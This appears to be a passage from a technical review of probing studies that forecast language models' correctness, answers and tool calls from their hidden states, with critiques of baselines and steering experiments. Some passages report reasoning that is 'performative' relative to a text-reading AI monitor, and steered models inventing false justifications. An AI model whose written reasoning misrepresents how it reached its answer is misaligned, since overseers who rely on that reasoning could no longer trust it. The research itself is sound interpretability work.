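| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

For five of the six models, the direction predicted correctness better on cities than on new trivia questions. The difference probably comes more from the questions than from the probe, because when a list mixes famous places like Barcelona with obscure ones like Hungerford, it is easy to tell which questions a model is likely to get right.

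Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained assessors on the same trivia answers, using a numerical summary of each question's text from a separate OpenAI model. On trivia, the best assessor beat the probe for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.898. On birth years, cities, medals and arithmetic, the probe beat both a simpler assessor and the model's own stated confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions were Qwen on medals, where the assessor did better, and Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where the model's stated confidence percentage scored 0.913 against the probe's 0.835. The choice of layer partly explains the arithmetic result. The probe used layer 76 of 80, which suited trivia, but at layer 32 the trivia direction reached 0.979 on arithmetic.

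A probe direction fitted to 160 trivia questions worked fairly well, and one fitted to 2,560 performed as well as one fitted to the full training set of 48,540.

Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions had the lowest probe scores, below even those the same model answered wrongly, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also reflects confidence. However, they had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer in training, which by itself lowers the scores of such questions. Part of the AUROC may therefore come from predicting abstention, which is probably easier than telling a right answer from a wrong one.

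The most extreme scores are consistent with the score measuring confidence. When Mistral 7B gave birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Its highest-scoring wrong answers included A. A. Milne, whose birth year it gave as 1892 instead of 1882. A famous name seems to raise the score even when the model gets the year wrong, much as familiarity with Andrej Karpathy's name stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from abstaining.

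Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, report higher figures on newer models and more obscure facts. They wrote questions in Arabic and English about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and drew eight answers to each question. For the probe, they took 5,000 facts per model, half of which the model knew (at least 75% of its answers were right) and half of which it got wrong all eight times. The probe's AUROC was 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Predicting from question length gave at most 0.58, and from the popularity of the Wikipedia article at most 0.60. The probe's AUROCs aren't comparable with those in the table, because the selection leaves out facts that a model got right at least once but less than 75% of the time, which are probably the hardest to classify. They also come from whichever layer scored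 best.

The two papers' findings on model size conflict. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent signal in their 70-billion-parameter model, but they tested only one model of that size, and it ranked second to last on birth years. Aijaz and colleagues found that the AUROC fell as models grew, but they tested only three models from two families. One possible reason for the fall is that the larger Gemma model can recall about twice as many of the facts as the smaller one, so the facts counted as known include more obscure ones that resemble the unknown facts.

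Larger models seem better at predicting, when asked, whether they will answer correctly. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a factual question correctly and used the probability of "yes" as the forecast. In the Qwen2.5 family, the forecast's AUROC was 0.519 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.819 for the one with 32 billion. Training models on new facts raised their accuracy but lowered the forecast's AUROC in six of seven models, by as much as 0.22.

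### Mathematics

The trivia direction was nearly useless on GSM8K, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.601. The prompts asked for the final number with no written working, and the models got only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems right. A direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted to GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, against about 50% for the trivia direction. These accuracies appear to weight right and wrong answers equally, since always predicting failure would score at least 55.7% on ordinary accuracy. So the hidden states carried some information about success on these problems, but the trivia direction captured little of it.

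Forecasts improve when the model can write out its solution and the probe is trained on similar problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on MATH, a set of harder, competition-style problems. Their linear probe predicted whether the majority vote of five answers would be correct. On MATH, it had an AUROC of 0.838 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.845 for the 7B version, compared with 0.771 and 0.761 for TF-IDF, a baseline that uses weighted word counts. On GSM8K, the probe reached 0.717 and 0.784 and TF-IDF only 0.582 and 0.568, so the wording of a GSM8K problem is evidently a weak predictor of whether these models will solve it.

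The paper's headline figures can mislead because they give equal weight to three test sets of very different sizes: MATH (5,000 problems), GSM8K (1,319) and the 2025 AIME competition (30). For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average is 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for majority votes. Most of the difference comes from the AIME, where the model's greedy answers were right on two of the 30 problems. On MATH the two figures are almost identical, at 0.837 and 0.838, although Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding is easier to forecast because it removes noise from the target.

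Text baselines sometimes predict correctness better than linear probes. For the greedy answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no special mathematical training, the number of words in the problem had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also asked whether hidden states reveal how hard a problem is for people. They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school competition, each with a difficulty score based on students' results. The scoring method, item response theory, resembles the rating system in chess. For each problem they also had the model's own success rate. A Spearman rank correlation measures how well a probe reproduces the order of the problems, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

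| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, TF-IDF | Success rate, probe | Success rate, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

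A probe on the hidden states predicts human difficulty much better than it predicts the model's own success rate, but the same is true of TF-IDF word counts. The hidden states improve on the word counts by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the success rate. Human difficulty is therefore easier for the probe to predict at least partly because it is easier to predict from the wording.

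The labels also differ in quality. The human scores come from many students, whereas GPT-OSS-20B's success rates come from only five answers per problem, which leaves many problems tied at five out of five. If 80% of the problems were tied this way, a probe that put all the problems in the right order but gave slightly different scores to the tied ones would have a rank correlation of at most $\sqrt{1-0.8^3} = 0.70$. Ties become more common as the model improves, which probably explains part of the fall from 0.58 to 0.40.

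Even so, difficulty for people and difficulty for the model are distinct. At every reasoning setting, the probe's forecast of GPT-OSS-20B's success predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did. The model reasoned longer on problems that people find hard, even when it solved them reliably. The earlier *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) found the same contrast across 60 models. Human difficulty was easy to read and became easier in better models, while difficulty estimates derived from language models were hard to read. That comparison used AMC problems for human difficulty and GSM8K for model-derived difficulty, so some of the gap could come from the problem sets. The later paper avoids this by using the same problems for both.

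### Code

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested predictions about code on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with unit tests. They counted a task as solved if at least one of five programs passed. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which solved only 14% of the tasks, and 0.90 for the 7B version, which solved 15%. TF-IDF came close, with 0.86 and 0.84. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, TF-IDF scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81. The figures for GPT-OSS-20B were lower, between 0.67 and 0.71.

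Di Cicco's probe had an AUROC of 0.881 when predicting whether the first program that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote for each of 444 tasks from the same benchmark would pass. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, and removing the effect of length lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.842. The paper's margin of ±0.008 covers only the variation between random splits of the same tasks. With 178 passes and 266 failures, the margin for a new set of tasks would be nearer ±0.03.

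Length is also a weak baseline. The tasks range from easy to hard, and word frequencies may indicate a good deal about a task's difficulty, since TF-IDF scored 0.83 to 0.86 for other models on this benchmark. Di Cicco did not test such a baseline, so the probe's advantage over a good text-based predictor could be much smaller than its advantage over length.

The model rarely recovered from a failure, which helps explain why a forecast from the prompt works so well here. After a failure, it saw its own code and the error message and could try again up to four times, but it fixed only 20 of the 266 failed programs. Failure in this case was mostly due to lasting properties of the task rather than bad luck on one attempt, and the prompt's hidden state can reflect such properties.

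### Longer reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings and found that longer reasoning made success harder to forecast with a linear probe. The probe's average AUROC for predicting whether the majority-vote answer was correct fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the high setting. They infer that the information remains in the hidden states but becomes less accessible to a linear probe.

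Their results for the separate test sets tell a different story:

| Test set | Problems | Accuracy, low to high | Linear probe, low to high | Neural network, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.848 to 0.855 | 0.831 to 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.767 to 0.680 | 0.763 to 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.731 to 0.375 | 0.769 to 0.858 |
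| Average of the three | | | 0.78 to 0.64 | 0.79 to 0.76 |

The accuracies of 86.6% and 92.0% are for MATH alone, where the linear probe did not get worse. About four-fifths of the fall in the average comes from the AIME, and without it the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. At the high setting the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC is based on 28 × 2 = 56 pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem. The probe ranked 21 of these pairs correctly, which gives the AUROC of 0.375. A probe with no information would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

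The neural network's recovery depends on the same two failures, for which it ranked 48 pairs correctly. It did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, and also at forecasting success rates on the AMC problems, where its rank correlation at the high setting was 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear probe. The recovery is therefore poor evidence that the signal has become nonlinear. These results don't rule that out, though, because the network had hundreds of thousands of weights and only 640 AMC problems to train on.

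The AMC problems, which are not part of the average, give better evidence that some fall is real. The linear probe's AUROC for the majority vote fell from 0.793 to 0.735 and then 0.691 across the three settings, and with 2,975 test problems the sampling error is only about 0.01. The fall on GSM8K is also larger than chance would usually produce. On code, the AUROC was 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69, which is no clear trend for 341 tasks, and accuracy stayed between 77% and 79%.

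Rarer failures could explain part of this. AUROC doesn't depend directly on how common failures are, but a probe needs examples of failure to learn from. If the training problems were as hard as the test problems, the AMC training set contained about 250 failures at the low setting and 100 at the high one. MATH still had about 480 at the high setting, and the probe's performance didn't drop much there.

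Models that fail equally often can differ in how predictable their failures are. GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B both solved 91.4% of the MATH problems, but the linear probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.842 for the former and 0.739 for the latter. A shortage of failures therefore can't explain the gap between them. For an ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't trained in long reasoning, the AUROC was 0.838. The models differ in other ways too, so these results don't isolate reasoning as the cause.

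More reasoning can also lower the best AUROC that any predictor could reach. In the earlier example, a model had a success rate of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, and the best possible AUROC for a majority vote of five was 0.92. If longer reasoning raises the success rate on the harder half to 0.8, the model fails much less often, but the best possible AUROC drops to 0.69, even for a predictor that has the exact success rates. The two halves are now nearly alike, so luck plays a larger part in which questions the model fails. Lugoloobi and colleagues do not estimate this limit for GPT-OSS-20B, so their figures don't show how much of the fall on the AMC problems a better probe could have avoided.

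Finally, the hidden state at the end of the prompt may come too early to predict correctness, because the reasoning that follows may decide the outcome. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupted Qwen2.5-3B at various points in its solutions to GSM8K problems and asked for the answer at once. With only the question, the model was right 1.5% of the time. After the first step of its reasoning, it still gave fewer than 5% as many right answers as after the whole chain. The model clearly had not worked out the answer by the end of the prompt, but a forecast of success requires only information about whether the model usually solves problems of that kind.

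Diffusion language models offer a way to watch that information grow. They start with every position of the output masked and fill in the text over many steps. Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, probed two such models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at several of 128 steps:

| Task | AUROC at the start | Best AUROC later |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data in a fixed format (JSON) | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
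| GSM8K | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Short programs | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

On most tasks, the starting figures were about the same as for a probe on the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model. On the JSON task, Chiu and Liu used the probe after the first step to pick the most promising of five random starts, but this did not improve the results. The early signal therefore reflected how hard the prompt was, and on the other three tasks the later steps added information about the particular run.

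In ordinary models, much of the signal about correctness is present soon after the model begins writing. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) had models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters answer 86 questions three times each. The AUROCs for correctness were 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 after 64 tokens, compared with 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90 for the full response. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the hidden state after the first reasoning step gave an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of the figure for the whole chain. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first step gave 0.686. This fits the idea that the outcome is decided later when a model reasons at length, but the probe was applied after the model had begun writing, and a result from one model may not generalize.

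If this explanation is right, reasoning should matter less for questions of fact. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) found that the quality of a model's internal representations stayed about the same while it answered factual questions but kept changing during reasoning tasks. Aijaz and colleagues ran Gemma-4-12B on their whole set of facts with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Of the Arabic facts that were unknown in at least one mode, 85% were unknown in both. A forecast from the question alone should therefore lose little accuracy when the model reasons first, but Aijaz and colleagues fitted probes only to models answering without reasoning, and fitted none to their two reasoning models, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B.

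## Forecasting which answer or action the model will choose

A probe can forecast a model's choice without information about which answer is right. If a model reliably makes a certain mistake, the probe can learn to predict that mistake. Forecasting is harder when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because its choice may depend on text it hasn't written yet when the probe reads the prompt's activations.

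### Answers that follow an explanation

Ashok and May extended their multiple-choice experiment to 27 classification datasets, adding sentiment, topic, toxicity and fact verification. Llama 3.1 8B normally wrote a short explanation and then its answer. When the probe on the prompt was confident enough, the system used early exit, returning the probe's forecast as the answer without having the model write anything. Early exit reduced the number of forward passes by 65% on average, and by 4.7% on the dataset where it helped least. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average and fell by at most 1.34.

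A rise in accuracy looks odd, since the probe learned to imitate the model and not to be right. It is possible because the two tend to go wrong on the same questions. Suppose there are two options, the probe commits on a share $c$ of questions and disagrees with the model on a share $d$ of those, and the model is right in a share $r$ of the disagreements. Using the probe's answers then lowers accuracy by

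$$c\,d\,(2r-1)$$

With $c = 0.65$, $d = 0.1$ and $r = 0.6$, the loss is 1.3 points, and with $r = 0.5$ there is no loss. Ashok and May found that the model was usually less accurate on the questions where the probe mispredicted its answer. The loss of accuracy can therefore be small without a near-perfect forecast of the model's answer. If the probe had to commit on every question, it would match the model's answer 88% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions, but much less often on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. When it could defer, it committed on an average of 37% of the questions across the eight multiple-choice datasets.

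Ashok and May also tested multiple-choice and sentiment probes on datasets used for neither training nor calibration. The savings rose to 81%, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points. The probes apparently made forecasts more often on unfamiliar data, but less accurately, which is consistent with overconfidence.

Forecasts were slightly less accurate when the model wrote more, but the correlation was about −0.06, so output length explains less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. The model's explanations were also short, so the result is weak evidence about models that write thousands of tokens.

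Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, compared tasks that differ in how much reasoning helps. They asked five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement fits a set of clues about the order of objects. They applied a difference-of-means probe to the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning.

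| Task | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC, range over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Sports | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 |

The probe with the highest of these scores must have predicted most of the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. It forecast Gemma 2 2B's answers to the anachronism questions with an AUROC of 0.997, although the model got only 77.2% of the questions right. A predictor that always gave the correct answer, using no information about the model, would have an AUROC of $a^2 + a(1-a) = a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy, or about 0.77 here. This assumes that both answers are equally common and that the model errs equally often in both directions. Sampling at a temperature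 of 0.7 also can't have changed many answers, because random changes would have limited how well any predictor could score.

Cox and colleagues conclude that the probes do worst where reasoning helps most. This is roughly true across tasks, although reasoning helped about as much on sports as on logical deduction, and the probes did much worse on logical deduction. The pattern reverses between models on logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Accuracy gain is a poor measure of how much reasoning matters because it is a net figure. If reasoning corrects 20% of a model's answers and makes another 20% wrong, accuracy stays the same although 40% of the answers have changed.

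Cox and colleagues also tested this more directly. They took 50 questions that a model had answered correctly, replaced its reasoning with "..." and had it answer immediately. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on sports, where 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers changed even though the probe had an AUROC of 0.956. Either the hidden state contained information the model couldn't use in an immediate answer, or the unusual format disrupted its answers.

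On logical deduction, the mismatch is reversed. The three smallest models changed only 0% to 2% of their answers, which suggests that they hardly needed the reasoning, yet the probes reached only about 0.7. This may be because the test used only correct answers. A model that usually answers "no" is mostly right when the correct answer is "no", and will probably give the same answer without reasoning. The test would then reveal little about the rarer "yes" answers, which the probe also has to predict.

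### Calling a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues forecast whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. They tested on When2Call and on a set they assembled from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Before the first reasoning token, the best linear probe had an AUROC above 0.95 for three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 for the other. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The forecasts made before the reasoning and at its end agreed in more than 80% of cases.

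Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, which would explain the dip. The position of the probe may also contribute. The last prompt token is always the same piece of the chat template, whereas the token 5% of the way into the reasoning could be any word in any part of an argument. This makes prediction harder for a linear probe, even if the model's likely choice hasn't changed.

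They report no text-only baseline. This is a serious gap because the prompt contains both the request and the list of tools, so a reader could often tell whether any of the tools fits. In When2Call, the list is sometimes empty. The BFCL set combines one collection in which the tools don't match the request with another in which they do, so a classifier might score well by recognising the style of each collection. Without a baseline, the AUROCs show that the call is predictable from the prompt, but not that the hidden states add information beyond the text. They are also weak evidence that the model had settled on an action before reasoning, because a good predictor given only the prompt might do equally well.

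Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, ran such a comparison for the related problem of identifying which tool a request needs. For each tool, they averaged the model's hidden states at the last prompt token over a few example requests, then matched each new request to the nearest average. On the BFCL benchmark, a sentence encoder (a separate model that turns text into a vector) did about as well as the hidden states, using only the request. On MetaTool, a benchmark with ten similar tools, the hidden states identified the right tool in 43% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, and the encoder did so in 75%.

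These figures concern the tool that the request needs, which may differ from the one the model picks. To isolate the model's choice, Wu and colleagues shuffled the list of tools. Shuffling leaves the request unchanged but sometimes changes the model's answer, and a predictor that ignores the order makes the same prediction either way. In these cases, the prediction from Gemma 3 4B's hidden state matched the answer the model gave for that order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only Gemma therefore gave clear evidence that this method detects the model's choice and not just the meaning of the request.

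A model may call a tool it does not need. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, had six models attempt tasks without tools and trained probes to predict which tasks they would fail, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. These probes forecast correctness and would have been a poor guide to the models' actions. When tools were available, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks that the models could mostly solve unaided. A possible reason, given in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), is that the instructions surrounding the request create a default tendency to call a tool, which the meaning of the request must then suppress.

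### Steering as a causal test

A probe may succeed because its direction in the hidden state influences the choice, or merely because it correlates with something that does. Steering tests for influence. Researchers take a direction $v$, often the difference between the average hidden states for the two choices, and add a multiple of it while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers then count how often the choice flips. A large push in any direction can disrupt a model, so they need a control, such as a vector of the same length at right angles to $v$. The control matters most when there are only two options, because a model damaged so badly that it guesses will flip half of its answers by chance.

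Cox and colleagues steered models away from their correct answers. Steering along the probe direction flipped more answers than steering along the orthogonal control for every model and task. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) summarises the result by saying that answers flipped in more than half of cases. The control's flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The probe direction's advantage was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because the control had less effect on them.

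The steered models often made up support for their new answers. One model justified a wrong answer about a sports sentence by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing such support takes competent reasoning, so the steering can't simply have broken the model. But their own classification of a random sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering weakens this argument. An AI judge labelled 108 of them as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general damage. Another 47 had a false premise that supported the answer, and 40 had true premises that didn't support it.

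Esakkiraja and colleagues steered tool calls in both directions, with 100 test cases for each figure. At the greatest strength they used, the flip rates in reasoning mode were:

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A control direction of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, flipped no choices, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction. One request was to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool adjusted the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

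Both groups applied the push at every token the model generated, including those that expressed the final choice. Their results therefore show that the direction can influence the choice, but not that the prompt's hidden state had already determined it, a limit Cox and colleagues acknowledge. Pushing at every token may also explain why Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning than without, since a longer output receives more pushes.

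Wu and colleagues steered the model only once, at the last prompt token. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the intended tool for 56% to 78% of 210 pairs of tools, while random vectors switched at most three pairs. The prompt already contained the opening of a tool call, so the model named the tool next, without reasoning first. At the last layer, steering did little more than raise the score of the name's first token, so it could not switch a call from get_weather to get_news, for example, because both names begin with "get". In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the steering direction switched more calls than a direction that only raised the first token's score, so part of the choice was present before the model converted it into a word.

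A direction that predicts a model's answer well may not be useful for steering the model. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons at length, the probe's AUROC for anachronisms was still above 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect. Either the answer didn't depend on this direction or the later reasoning compensated for the steering.

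Planned rhymes are another case where what a probe can read differs from what the model uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete couplets. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". They trained probes at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, but in couplets they did far better. Probes at the line break also outperformed probes at the next position, by a margin that generally grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the largest.

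Ma and Rui then used activation patching, a causal test that replaces a hidden state with one from another prompt. If the replacement comes from a couplet with a different rhyme and the model switches to that rhyme, the model must be using the information at that position. Patching at the line break switched the rhyme in 63% of completions in Gemma 3 27B (95% interval 48% to 78%) but in almost none in Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, although a probe could also read it at the line break. This difference doesn't affect forecasts of the rhyme, but it matters for attempts to change the rhyme by editing the hidden state that the probe reads.

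### Choices that form during the reasoning

In some tasks, the hidden state at the end of the prompt reveals little about the choice. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must either speak or stay silent. They read the hidden states of Qwen3-8B before, during and after its reasoning and compared them with a TF-IDF classifier that saw only the text of the conversation:

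| Point at which the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text of the conversation only | 0.631 |
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

The margin of 0.033 over the text baseline is within the variation between data splits. By the end, the model may have written its conclusion, so the high figure there may come from the probe detecting that text. These measurements use 196 cases built from short, reconstructed conversations. With full conversations, Mendi and Bent found that the activations gave a modest signal beyond what the text provided, even before the reasoning began.

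Their controls may explain part of the contrast with tool calls. They compared cases within one type of conversation, because a probe trained on a mixture of types could distinguish the data sources. When they used a mixture, the forecast made before the reasoning looked better than it should have. Esakkiraja and colleagues' BFCL set is also a mixture.

Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the same model to decide immediately, without reasoning. The probe at the end of the prompt then had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text. This is expected because the next token was the decision itself. But it shows that the low figure for the reasoning version can't be due to the conversations being impossible to judge in one pass, or to the probe being too weak to read a choice at that position.

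Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared easy and hard questions using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A linear probe on a single token performed near chance when it had to work at any point in the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. In its simplest form, it computes

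$$p = \text{softmax}\Big(W \sum_t a_t h_t\Big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

where the vector $q$ determines which tokens count and the matrix $W$ turns their weighted average into scores for the four options.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe could often predict the final answer from the start of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout in 215 of 522 cases. In one of these, a question about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's forecast stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe started near chance and improved gradually as the model reasoned.

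Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning in the easy cases "performative" because a second AI model that read it could not name the answer until later. However, they told this monitor to reply "N/A" unless the text so far pointed to an answer, to stop it from solving the question itself, so it was not the usual kind of text-only predictor. DeepSeek-R1 gets most MMLU questions right, so another strong model could forecast many of its answers by answering the questions. The experiment shows that the answer can be read from the hidden states before it appears in the written reasoning, but not that it couldn't have been predicted from the question alone.

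The probe can also be used to stop the model's reasoning early. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) similarly uses a probe to find the point in a chain of reasoning after which further steps no longer affect the answer.

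A probe that reads hidden states during the reasoning can also detect the next word rather than the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this with synthetic puzzles in which a model works through several candidates before choosing one. They read the hidden state just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, and used only cases in which it hadn't yet named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to appear with 96.6% accuracy, against 23.4% for guessing. A second probe, reading the same hidden states, identified the final answer with 22.1% accuracy, close to the 18.6% for guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two probes' accuracies were 86.7% and 24.0%.

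The probe could predict the final answer reliably only just before the model wrote it. Its accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Han and colleagues also replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. This changed the next name in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%. They call this test exploratory, and an earlier attempt at steering had failed its own check, so the result is weak evidence about what causes the final answer.

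The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU. There, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by 23. Even before the model had referred to any option, the final-answer probe was 40 points above its baseline. On questions the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it wasn't just solving the questions. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but some probes failed to train, and the cause of the reversal remains unknown.

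This confusion is less of a problem for forecasts from the last prompt token, because the next word is rarely one of the candidates unless the model opens with its answer. For forecasts from later tokens, researchers can repeat Han and colleagues' control by training a second probe to predict the next candidate mentioned.

### What one pass over the prompt settles

A model applies each of its layers once to the prompt before it writes anything, then applies them again for each reasoning token, with access to the words it has written so far. A probe at the end of the prompt can read only what the first pass computed. It can forecast the answer if that pass already favours one strongly enough that the reasoning won't change it, but not if the model works the answer out in later passes.

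The puzzles used by Han and colleagues are the clearest example of answers that a probe could not predict before the model reasoned. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them after reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt identified its final answer only 17.8% of the time, about the same as guessing (18.0%). Llama 3.1 8B solved 17.8% of the puzzles when it had to answer immediately and 51.1% when it could reason first. Computing the answer from the prompt takes something like the reasoning itself, which a linear function of one hidden state cannot do.

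The same account explains why model size can matter. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On MMLU-Redux, their probes generally predicted the answer at the start of the reasoning more accurately for larger models, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter model the probe's accuracy started near chance. A larger model can recall more facts in a single pass, so it may answer from memory a question that a small model has to reason through. This trend applies to a fixed set of questions. If people give stronger models harder questions, the answers may not become easier to forecast.

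It also suggests an easy check to run before training a probe. Researchers can have the model answer a sample of questions immediately, then let it reason and see how often the two answers match. High agreement suggests that a forecast from the prompt could work, although Gemma 2 9B's answers about sport show that a probe can succeed even when agreement is low. The check should include questions the model gets wrong, because a model's preference among the answers can be stable and wrong. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes when that preference becomes stable from whether the model will be right.

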